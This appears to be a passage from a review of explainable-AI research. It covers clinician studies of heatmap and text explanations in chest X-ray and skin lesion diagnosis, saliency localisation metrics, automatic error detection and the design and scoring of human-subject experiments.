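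Each person judged 80 X-rays in four blocks of 20. The blocks showed the AI's advice alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. Participants believed that each block used a different AI, but the same classifier produced all the advice. The written explanations came from a model trained on sentences from radiology reports, so they used the language doctors use with each other. The top fifth of performers earned double pay.

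Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was correct, from 1 to 7. An explanation could score well even when the advice was wrong, for example by describing signs that were really in the X-ray. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the middle, which gives four combinations:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated low | Revealing | Confusing |
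| Explanation rated high | Misleading | Convincing |

In one case, the AI wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped clinicians see the mistake. In another, its good explanations led clinicians to agree when it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs.

Over all 80 X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of display. Differences appeared only when Kayser and colleagues separated right advice from wrong. When the advice was wrong, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. If the text was also highly rated, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. The tendency to agree helped when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and people then did 6.6 points better with text than with a heatmap.

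The combination of text and heatmap did best when the explanation's quality matched the correctness of the advice: a good explanation for right advice or a poor one for wrong advice. In those cases it beat the advice alone by 6.3 points and text alone by 7.1. But a hospital can't show only those cases without knowing in advance when the AI is wrong. Adding a heatmap to a text explanation looks safer than showing the text alone, but the experiment doesn't show that, overall, it beats giving no explanation.

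In contrast to these results, participants ranked text first on average and heatmaps last, below no explanation at all. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text. Participants took longer with text explanations, averaging 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds for the advice alone.

These clinicians were more easily misled than the physicians in the skin study, which weakens the claim that medical training protects people from persuasive text. The difference most likely comes from the task. When people judge whether one named finding is present, wrong advice has a real chance of changing a right answer, but accuracy in the skin task started so low that there were few right answers to change. Kayser and colleagues also included students, who were more deferential in the skin study.

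### Biased models and other explanation types

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study in *JAMA*, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a model's systematic errors. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

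Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own. Advice from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. Advice from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Heatmaps reduced the loss from the biased model by about 2.3 points, which was not significant.

This is strong evidence because the study had a large sample of practising clinicians, a comparison group without heatmaps and separate results for the faulty models. It also extends the findings of Adebayo and colleagues on dog classifiers to trained users, whose knowledge of what pneumonia looks like did not make the heatmaps a reliable warning of a faulty model.

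In *Care to Explain?* (*Radiology*, 2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues had 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. They compared "local" explanations, which marked the evidence on the patient's own X-ray, with "global" ones, which showed similar X-rays from other cases.

When the AI's advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with local explanations and 85.3% accurate with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Local explanations, which mark the evidence, therefore made right advice more persuasive, but neither kind kept most physicians from erring when the AI did. The study compared only these two kinds of explanation, so it can't show whether physicians would have caught more errors with the advice alone. Many of the physicians were radiologists, and their expertise did not fully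 protect them from wrong advice.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Doctors have to guess why a region highlighted in a heatmap matters. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a classifier that explains its diagnosis by naming each feature it finds and outlining where it is. They trained it on 3,611 magnified images of skin lesions in which 14 dermatologists had marked the features they used, such as grey patterns or thick branching lines. The classifier reports a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. These features are part of how it reaches its diagnosis, unlike GPT-4V's text in the skin photograph study.

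In the first phase of the study, clinicians diagnosed images alone. In the second they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and in the third they also saw its explanation and how certain it was. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that people identify correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{melanomas identified}}{\text{all melanomas}} + \frac{\text{nevi identified}}{\text{all nevi}}\right)$$

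Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose from 66.2% when they worked alone to 72.3% when they saw the classifier's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%. They also agreed with the classifier slightly more often. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, a difference that could be due to chance, so there was no sign that the explanations helped clinicians reject its mistakes.

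The follow-up had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation. The difference was significant, but it amounts to less than half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 images. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

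Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why accuracy rose this time. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its test images was 86.5%, compared with 81% before. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. The display also showed only the explanation the classifier was most confident about, whereas the earlier version listed every feature the classifier found.

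The order of the phases may also explain some of the gain. Everyone saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so the second look itself could have helped. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few of the medical images they have seen, though the evidence they cite is from radiology. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have revealed whether the order mattered.

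The gain also does not show that dermatologists caught more errors. In the cases used for the eye-movement analysis, they disagreed with the system 109 times out of 753 without explanations and 95 times with them. Following a fairly accurate system slightly more often would by itself raise the average. For cases where the system was wrong, Chanda and colleagues report only, in a passage about eye movements, that the two phases did not differ significantly.

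In the phase with explanations, eye tracking showed that dermatologists made more fixations on the screen when they disagreed (22.7 on average) than when they agreed (16.7). The pattern was similar without explanations, so people seem to look harder at a doubtful diagnosis either way.

### Higher averages and caught errors

A study can show that explanations help people catch errors only if it reports results for wrong advice separately and compares them with results for the same kind of advice without explanations. The chest X-ray studies by Kayser and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues, the lay part of the skin photograph study, and the 2024 melanoma study all do this, and none found a significant overall improvement in rejecting wrong advice. The physicians' part of the skin photograph study also makes this comparison, but starting accuracy was too low for the result to be informative.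 The 2025 melanoma study shows only that average accuracy rose.

The study's dermatologists were also working on their own kind of image, with explanations built from features they already used. A specialist can check whether a grey pattern is really there and whether it matters, but a lay person mostly can't do the same for an irregular border. The explanations may therefore have helped in a way the other studies couldn't detect. Reporting how often the dermatologists overruled the system when it was wrong, with and without the explanation, would test this directly.

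The evidence is mixed on whether experience within these groups affects how much explanations help. In a 2024 study, clinicians with more experience examining magnified skin images gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely examined such images lost the most. Chanda and colleagues found no such relationship in 2025, perhaps because they measured years of practice instead of how often people used the technique.

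### Answering before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, because people who saw the advice first were more often deferential. Among physicians who read the text, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. However, each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference is roughly four people. Among lay people, the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant after adjustment.

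The order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Answering first is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little effort and records what the doctor thought independently. Doctors could also use disagreements between that record and the AI's diagnosis to identify cases that need a closer look, without relying on the explanation to reveal the mistake.

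## How agreement with expert annotation differs from usefulness

Experiments with doctors are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure how well a heatmap agrees with expert annotation instead. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean the map is more useful to a doctor, because the score depends only on the map and the region the expert marked. Usefulness also depends on whether the model is right and what the doctor has to decide.

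### How the scores work

In the pointing game, a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point lies inside the marked region. A method's hit rate is the share of images on which its heatmap scores a hit. Some versions accept near misses. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, used a tolerance of 15 pixels.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. A program first picks a threshold and keeps only the pixels of the heatmap above it. If $B$ is the set of pixels it keeps and $A$ is the region the annotator marked, then

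$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}$$

The result is 0 when the regions don't overlap and 1 when they match exactly. In *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2023) also calculate precision, the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$, and recall, the share of $A$ that $B$ covers.

Weakly supervised localisation uses IoU to pass or fail a map. The program draws a box around the pixels it kept, and the map passes if this box and the annotator's box have an IoU above 0.5. The method is called weakly supervised because the network was trained on labels without boxes.

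Suppose a picture consists of 100 equal squares and the annotator's box covers 20 of them. The heatmap's box covers 30 squares, 15 of them inside the annotator's box. The IoU is $15/(20+30-15) \approx 0.43$, so the heatmap fails, although it counts as a hit in the pointing game if its hottest point is inside the annotator's box. With a higher threshold, the heatmap's box might shrink to 18 squares and still cover the same 15. The same heatmap then passes, with an IoU of $15/(20+18-15) \approx 0.65$.

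Coarse maps are at a particular disadvantage because a highlighted box $\rho$ times as large as the annotation cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) found that Grad-CAM's boxes were typically 2.8 times as large as the radiologist's, which limits the IoU to about 0.36 even when the box is perfectly centred.

### How experts mark images and how far they agree

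Several chest X-ray studies use Stanford AIMI's *CheXlocalize*, a set of expert outlines that accompanies *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022). Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience according to *SHAMSUL* (2023), outlined ten kinds of finding on 902 X-rays, marking only those that were present. Three other radiologists then outlined the findings on 668 of the same X-rays and chose each finding's most representative point. Comparing their marks with the original outlines gives a human benchmark for saliency heatmaps.

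Saporta and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods against this benchmark. The heatmaps did worse than the human experts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. *Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) gives average hit rates across nine findings of 59.9% for heatmaps based on Grad-CAM and 80.1% for the radiologists. Even an expert's chosen point therefore fell outside the other experts' outline about a fifth of the time.

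Experts agree less on how far a finding extends. In *CheXTemporal* (2026), the boxes that different radiologists drew for the same finding had an average IoU of about 0.43. Only 39% reached 0.5, so most would have failed the localisation test against a colleague's box. Agreement was highest for enlarged hearts, at about 0.70, and fell to about 0.31 for some findings with less distinct edges. *CheXthought* (2026) reports a higher average, 0.60 over 56,248 pairs of annotations. Senior doctors agreed slightly less than trainees did, so inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement.

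A heatmap can also score well because a finding is usually in the same place. To measure this, Qiu kept each heatmap's box at its original size but moved it, for example to the centre of the image. With a lenient pass mark, a fixed box located every enlarged heart. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the best of the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one collection, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Radiologists beat them on four to seven findings, but also failed to beat them on some.

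Gosai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they asked general-purpose AI models to choose a square on a grid laid over the X-ray. GPT-4o consistently chose central squares for enlarged hearts and was right 89.1% of the time. The newer GPT-5 varied its answers more, as the true locations do, and was right 72.0% of the time. GPT-5 was more accurate on average across all nine findings (49.7% vs. 39.1%), because most findings don't have such a predictable location.

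For everyday photographs, the annotators don't need to be experts. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked ten crowd workers per image to circle the areas that best explained the object. They combined the answers into a graded mask that gives more weight to areas more people chose. A dog's face, for example, usually gets more weight than its back, whereas an ordinary outline gives both equal weight.

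To compare a heatmap with the mask, Mohseni and colleagues averaged the difference between them over all $N$ pixels and subtracted the result from 1:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |E_i - A_i|$$

Here $E_i$ is the heatmap's value at pixel $i$ and $A_i$ is the mask's value, both between 0 and 1. If a dog's ear has a value of 0.9 in the mask and 0.4 in the heatmap, each pixel of the ear adds an error of 0.5. This score needs no threshold, so it avoids the problem in the example with the 100 squares.

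They then asked 200 other workers to rate how well Grad-CAM heatmaps explained pictures of cats and dogs. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with scores based on the graded masks and at 0.27 with scores based on plain outlines. The graded masks are therefore a better guide to which heatmaps people like, but nobody in the study had to use a heatmap to make a decision. Raters were also less critical of maps that highlighted background than of maps that missed part of the animal, so they may overlook background highlights that could reveal a biased network.

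Such a highlight gets no credit under the masks either. Mohseni and colleagues removed everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for unsteady mouse movements, which also removed any background that workers had circled on purpose. Other annotations don't record people's reasoning at all. For photographs of cats and dogs, Zhang and colleagues use the outline of the whole animal as a stand-in for a human explanation.

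### A husky in the snow

Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" because the picture contains snow, as Ribeiro and colleagues' deliberately bad classifier did. The picture again has 100 squares, and the husky covers 30. One heatmap highlights 25 squares, mostly snow, with two on the dog's paws. Another highlights 28, with 24 on the dog.

| Heatmap | Squares highlighted | Squares on the husky | IoU | Hottest point | What a person could learn |
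|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 25 | 2 | 2/53 ≈ 0.04 | Miss | The label probably rests on the background |
| Animal | 28 | 24 | 24/34 ≈ 0.71 | Hit | Nothing looks wrong |

The animal map scores better on both measures, although it misrepresents the network. It also makes the mistake harder to notice, because a husky's face looks enough like a wolf's that the highlight seems reasonable. The snow map gives people a reason to question the label.

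Agreement with annotation depends both on whether the network used the region an expert would use and on whether the heatmap correctly shows what the network used. The snow map scores badly because of a fault in the network, not in the map. Zhang and colleagues give a medical example. If every training scan with a lung nodule has a watermark, the network may learn to detect the watermark, and an accurate heatmap will then miss the nodule. They want explanations that are both faithful and in agreement with experts. That is a sensible goal for a whole system, but a developer can't tell from an overlap score alone whether to fix the network or replace the heatmap method.

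Researchers sometimes treat agreement with annotation as a measure of faithfulness. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), for example, lists the pointing game and IoU among the measures of fidelity (faithfulness). These metrics measure faithfulness only if the network relies on the annotated region, which is difficult to guarantee even with artificial pictures. *AttributionLab* describes a network that learned from pictures with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge, and reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. To know for certain which pixels matter, *AttributionLab* sets a network's weights by hand, so that overlap with those pixels is a fair test of faithfulness.

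A method can also raise its overlap score by adding information that the classifier never used. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's heatmap by a map of unusual areas from another network, which was trained without disease labels. In an exploratory comparison at equal box sizes, PACE did better than the ordinary heatmaps on strict overlap. But when Qiu covered parts of the X-ray and measured how the classifier's output changed, PACE was the least faithful of the three methods tested. PACE may therefore locate lesions better than the other methods while explaining the classifier's answer less accurately.

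A low score does not make a map better. If the network had mistaken the husky for a wolf because of its face, a map highlighting the snow would be inaccurate and misleading. Even an accurate map highlighting the snow can lead to a bad decision, because it might persuade someone to reject the label when the network has correctly identified a wolf standing in snow.

### Whether the scores predict people's performance

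For each image set, Nguyen and colleagues took the 150 photographs that ResNet-34 had labelled correctly and calculated all three localisation scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation heatmaps. They then correlated each score with how often people who used the heatmaps had made the right decision about the photograph.

| Heatmap and images | IoU | Weakly supervised localisation | Pointing game |
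|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM, Dogs | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |
| Extremal Perturbation, both sets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.22, would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy. People often made the right decision when the heatmap barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

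These figures probably understate the relationship somewhat. Some combinations of photograph and heatmap had as few as two participants, so the accuracy estimates for each picture are very rough, and random error pushes correlations towards zero. On ImageNet, people using Grad-CAM also accepted 89% of the correct labels, which left little variation for any score to predict.

A more serious limitation is that the correlations come only from photographs the network labelled correctly, where the right decision was to accept the label. Nguyen and colleagues left out the mislabelled ones because the annotator's box marks the true class. If the network labels a husky "wolf", the heatmap explains "wolf" but the box marks the husky, so it is unclear what their overlap should mean.

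The small positive correlations for Grad-CAM mean that people were slightly more likely to accept a label when the heatmap was on the object. If people did the same with wrong labels, well-placed heatmaps would make them miss more errors. A stronger correlation on these photographs would therefore have been poor evidence that maps with high localisation scores help people catch mistakes.

In HIVE, Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison for Grad-CAM, using IoU, the pointing game and an energy-based pointing game, which measures how much of the heatmap's total intensity falls inside the box. In the agreement task, all three scores had near-zero correlations with people's confidence in the prediction. In the distinction task, the scores had no meaningful relationship with which of the four explanations people chose. The main paper doesn't give separate correlations for right and wrong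 predictions, so it doesn't supply the results missing from Nguyen and colleagues' study.

The medical experiments offer some indirect evidence that an explanation an expert might approve of can give little protection when the model is wrong. In the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues, the text explanations that radiologists rated highly made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In the 2024 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations modelled on dermatologists' own marks did not help doctors reject the classifier's mistakes.

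### Heatmaps as an automatic error detector

If heatmaps look different when a model is wrong, a program might be able to detect the difference without human help. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this on a large scale in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on other NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi.

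Each network made 303,768 decisions, each about whether one X-ray showed one of 12 findings. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive results were false alarms, depending on the network and the site.

Across 520 findings from Stanford, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the experts' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. The radiologists' figure is higher than the 80.1% from Gosai and colleagues partly because it pools all the findings, whereas theirs gives each kind of finding equal weight.

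A false alarm has no lesion for an expert to outline, so a lesion-based score can't help to identify it. Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heatmap's total inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heatmap's total value, $E$ is 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole image would score 1.

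They then tested whether $E$ could separate correct positive results from false alarms. They measured this by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct positive result scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm. A useless score gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. For comparison, they also tested the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the cut-off for reporting a finding. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121.

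| Test site | Confidence alone | Heatmap score alone | Change from adding the heatmap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

The last column shows the effect of adding $E$ to a detector that already combined confidence with how much the network's answer changed when the X-ray was mirrored. With ViT-B/16, the effect was between 0.000 and +0.005. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, Chapagai and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

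In Hanoi, the heatmap score contained some information, but adding it made the detector worse. The detector had learned from the NIH images. In those images, after accounting for confidence, heatmaps that concentrated more on the chest were slightly more likely to accompany a false alarm. In Hanoi they were more likely to accompany a correct result, so the detector adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction. Much of this reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network reported at each site. A hospital could not know in advance which direction applied to its own patients.

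The way DenseNet-121 works helps to explain why the heatmap added so little. For a network of this kind, Grad-CAM shows the positive part of an older heatmap called a class activation map, $M_c$, which satisfies

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c)$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map in cells, $z_c$ is the network's score for finding $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Adding up the whole map therefore gives back the score on which the network's confidence is based. The map adds only the location of the evidence, and confident false alarms, like correct results, usually come from strong evidence inside the chest.

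The heatmap score helped somewhat with findings that the network had missed. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labelled X-rays from Stanford, adding $E$ raised the area under the curve by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16. But they think a hospital would do better to use such labels to adjust the network's cut-offs. With the original cut-offs, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford.

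This tested an automatic detector rather than people. A radiologist could notice that a heatmap highlights the wrong lung, while $E$ would give full credit because both lungs are in the chest. The result doesn't show whether doctors could catch more errors by looking at the maps. It does count against doctors or hospitals trusting a prediction because its heatmap is in a plausible place, since most of DenseNet-121's false alarms would pass that check.

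### When annotation is the right standard

There are strong practical reasons to use expert annotation. Scoring explanations against the same annotations gives the same result each time, whereas experiments with people vary from one group to the next. Mohseni and colleagues note that participants can't unlearn what they have seen and retake the test as beginners. Zhang and colleagues add that questionnaires about explanations are hard to scale up and depend on respondents' views.

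Annotations save money mainly because they can be reused. Mohseni and colleagues paid workers $0.40 to mark ten images plus two practice ones, so ten sets of marks for 100 images would cost about $40 in wages. Colin and colleagues and Kim and colleagues gave costs in the same range for testing one method on people. But a second experiment with people costs about as much as the first, whereas a second heatmap method can be tested against the same annotations for almost nothing. A team that changes its method every week could hardly run a new human study each time.

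Annotation also lets non-experts use expert knowledge. Most online participants couldn't judge whether a heatmap on an X-ray makes medical sense, and a developer may not be able to either. Outlines drawn by two radiologists can give participants and developers a standard to check the heatmap against, as long as they remember how much experts disagree about the edges.

Low agreement with expert annotations can be a sign of a problem in the network itself. If a heatmap method has passed separate tests of faithfulness and its maps repeatedly miss the animal in photographs of huskies and wolves, the network probably relies on the background. A computer could find this pattern across thousands of photographs and show people the worst cases. The score would then be used to find suspicious networks, and a high score would not prove that the heatmaps help anyone.

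Agreement with expert annotation is most appropriate as a measure when the task is to locate something. Gosai and colleagues explain that medical regulation treats software that locates a possible abnormality separately from software that diagnoses it, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. If a tool's job is to show a radiologist where to look, the expert's outline is the correct answer, and overlap with it measures the tool's actual output. The chocolate-mould experiment by Müller and colleagues supports this, since the boxes that helped people were the correctly placed ones.

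Even for such a tool, the score covers only images that contain a finding. Gosai and colleagues told the models that each finding was present before asking where it was, and *CheXlocalize* has no outlines for absent findings. A tool could locate every real lesion perfectly and still point radiologists to healthy tissue in half of its alerts. Anyone choosing one would need its false-alarm rate as well as its localisation score.

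## What the study designs share and where they differ

Experiments on explanations differ mainly in what participants can see when they answer, which determines what a high score proves.

| Design | What people see | What they answer | Explanation visible at test? | Usual baseline | What a high score proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Only the pixels a heatmap ranks highest | What the picture shows | Yes, as the visible pixels | Other heatmaps, random pixels | The highlighted parts are recognisable |
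| Naming with help | The whole picture, the model's label and an explanation | The species or diagnosis | Yes | People alone, or with the label only | People name more pictures correctly with the explanation |
| Accept-or-reject | The picture, one label and an explanation | Whether the label is right | Yes | Label with confidence, AI alone, control explanation | People can tell right labels from wrong ones, if the study scores both |
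| Choice of four | The picture and explanations for four unnamed classes | Which class is right | Yes | Chance (25%) | The right class has the most convincing explanation |
| Forward simulation, explanation shown | The picture and an explanation, without the label | What the model will output | Yes | The same task without explanations | People can work out the output from the explanation |
| Forward simulation, explanation hidden | Explained examples, then new pictures | What the model will output | No | The same examples unexplained, control explanation | People learned something about the model that applies to new pictures |
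| Bias detection | Several pictures with labels and explanations | Which clue the model uses, or whether to use the model | Usually | Labels only, a sound model | People can find that clue or reject that faulty model |

An explanation method can do well in one design and badly in another. Grad-CAM helped people predict the labels of a husky-wolf network, but people checking ImageNet labels did about as well with Grad-CAM as with a control map that didn't depend on the classifier.

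### Attention and display

Forward simulation makes people study an explanation that they might skip when making their own decision. This can affect the results, as in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. When the AI's explanations were wrong in the simulation task, participants predicted its answer 40% of the time with similar plates and 41% with ingredient lists. But in the real task, the two kinds of explanation differed by 15 percentage points when the recommendation was wrong.

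Asking people to talk while they work can have a similar effect. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar plates, whereas most people who did it silently preferred the ingredient lists. The researchers suspect that talking made participants examine the explanations more closely. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that think-aloud studies may overestimate how carefully people will read an explanation in ordinary use.

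How a saliency map is drawn also affects people's judgements. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, showed 90 people Grad-CAM maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that displayed only the region above a threshold. Each person saw one style. For every picture, they saw nine versions with different settings and selected those that captured the outlined object.

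The number of versions people selected rose as the map overlapped better with the object, nearly twice as fast with heatmaps and contours as with masks. For one picture of a polar bear, a participant accepted six of the nine heatmaps, while another accepted only three of the nine masks made from the same Grad-CAM map. Faint colours apparently let viewers ignore weakly highlighted areas, whereas a mask makes everything above the threshold look equally important.

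People also tolerated maps that spread beyond the object more readily than maps that missed part of it, which agrees with the ratings Mohseni and colleagues collected. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map fitted the object, so the effect of display on catching errors remains untested.

When a study compares explanation methods in their original formats, differences in the results may partly reflect graphic design. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey of 148 people. Pilot participants found the different formats confusing, so the survey's designer redrew all the maps in one style. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not apply to the original displays. HIVE's simplified prototypes have the same problem.

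### Scoring right and wrong predictions separately

In HIVE's agreement task, people who saw Grad-CAM explanations for birds accepted 72.4% of correct predictions and rejected 32.8% of wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most classifiers are right more than half the time, so the two figures rarely deserve equal weight in practice. If $p$ is the share of predictions that are correct, $h$ the share of correct predictions people accept and $r$ the share of wrong ones they reject, the accuracy of their final decisions is

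$$\text{accuracy} = p\,h + (1-p)\,r$$

With a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives a score of $0.8 \times 72.4 + 0.2 \times 32.8 \approx 64.5\%$, while accepting everything would score 80%. If people's acceptance rates stayed the same, they would do better than both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if the model was right between about 48% and 54% of the time.

Neither accuracy figure separates the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones from a general tendency to say yes. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements in psychology, measures them separately. Let $H$ be the share of correct predictions people accept and $F$ the share of wrong predictions they accept. Then

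$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is 0 when people accept right and wrong predictions equally often. Response bias, $c$, is negative when people tend to accept predictions and positive when they tend to reject them.

For Grad-CAM in HIVE, $z(0.724) \approx 0.595$ and $z(0.672) \approx 0.445$, so $d' \approx 0.15$ and $c \approx -0.52$. People could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones and tended to accept both. With the same sensitivity but no bias towards accepting, they would still have judged only about 53% of predictions correctly, given equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

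The next table shows the same calculation for the accept-or-reject experiments by Nguyen and colleagues. The figures are approximate because they are based on averages over groups of people and on the assumption that the evidence is equally variable for right and wrong predictions.

| Study and display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Sensitivity $d'$ | Bias $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
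| 2021, dogs, confidence only | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| 2021, dogs, salient-object map | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| 2021, dogs, nearest neighbours | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 | −0.63 |
| 2022, birds, no explanation | 89.9% | 58.8% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| 2022, birds, CHM-Corr with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

On dogs, sensitivity was the same with the salient-object map as with the confidence score alone, so the map only made people more doubtful. With CHM-Corr, people accepted 12 percentage points fewer wrong bird labels than with no explanation, but their sensitivity rose only slightly. If their bias had stayed at −0.75, the higher sensitivity would have reduced acceptance of wrong labels by only about two points, so most of the difference came from greater caution. Some may also have come from the two classifiers' different pictures.

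More caution is not always better. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best bias is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a model that is right 80% of the time and people with a sensitivity of 0.15, the best bias, $c^*$, is about −9, which in practice means accepting every prediction. If accepting a wrong prediction is four times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best bias is 0. Researchers can measure sensitivity without knowing how bad each error is, but they need that information to determine how cautious people should be.

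*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws a related distinction between two ways of judging reliance. Reliance can be outcome-graded, where accepting an answer that turns out to be wrong is always a mistake, or strategy-graded, where it depends on whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person knew. Someone who is right 60% of the time and defers to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time is behaving sensibly, even when the AI errs. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard, but researchers still need the outcomes to find out whether an explanation exposes errors, because a person can follow a good strategy while learning nothing from the explanation.

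### What the baseline shows

How useful an explanation appears also depends on what researchers compare it with. In the real task by Buçinca and colleagues, people were 46% accurate alone, 68% with the AI's recommendation, and 74% with both the recommendation and an explanation. The AI itself was 75% accurate. Accuracy with the explanation was therefore 28 percentage points higher than that of people alone, 6 points higher than with the recommendation only, and 1 point lower than the AI's.

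Each baseline answers a different question:

- **Chance** shows whether people got any useful information from the display.
- **People working alone** show whether the whole system helps, but not whether the explanation does.
- **The label with its confidence score** isolates what the explanation adds.
- **The AI alone** shows whether involving a person improves accuracy at all.
- **A control explanation** shows whether the benefit depends on information about the model.

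Being more accurate than the AI alone is a demanding test, but some people will pass it by luck when there are few questions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people (30%) who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations written to persuade. Comparing these shares between conditions is more informative than the 30% figure alone.

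*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply information people lack. Its reanalysis of an experiment on judging the sentiment of texts found that the explanations contained little such information, so it was unsurprising that they helped only slightly. Such a pilot could spare researchers a large study of an explanation that had no realistic chance of helping.

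The choice of baseline also explains much of the difference between optimistic and pessimistic summaries of the field. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles on various classification tasks. Its results are differences between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation (standardised differences).

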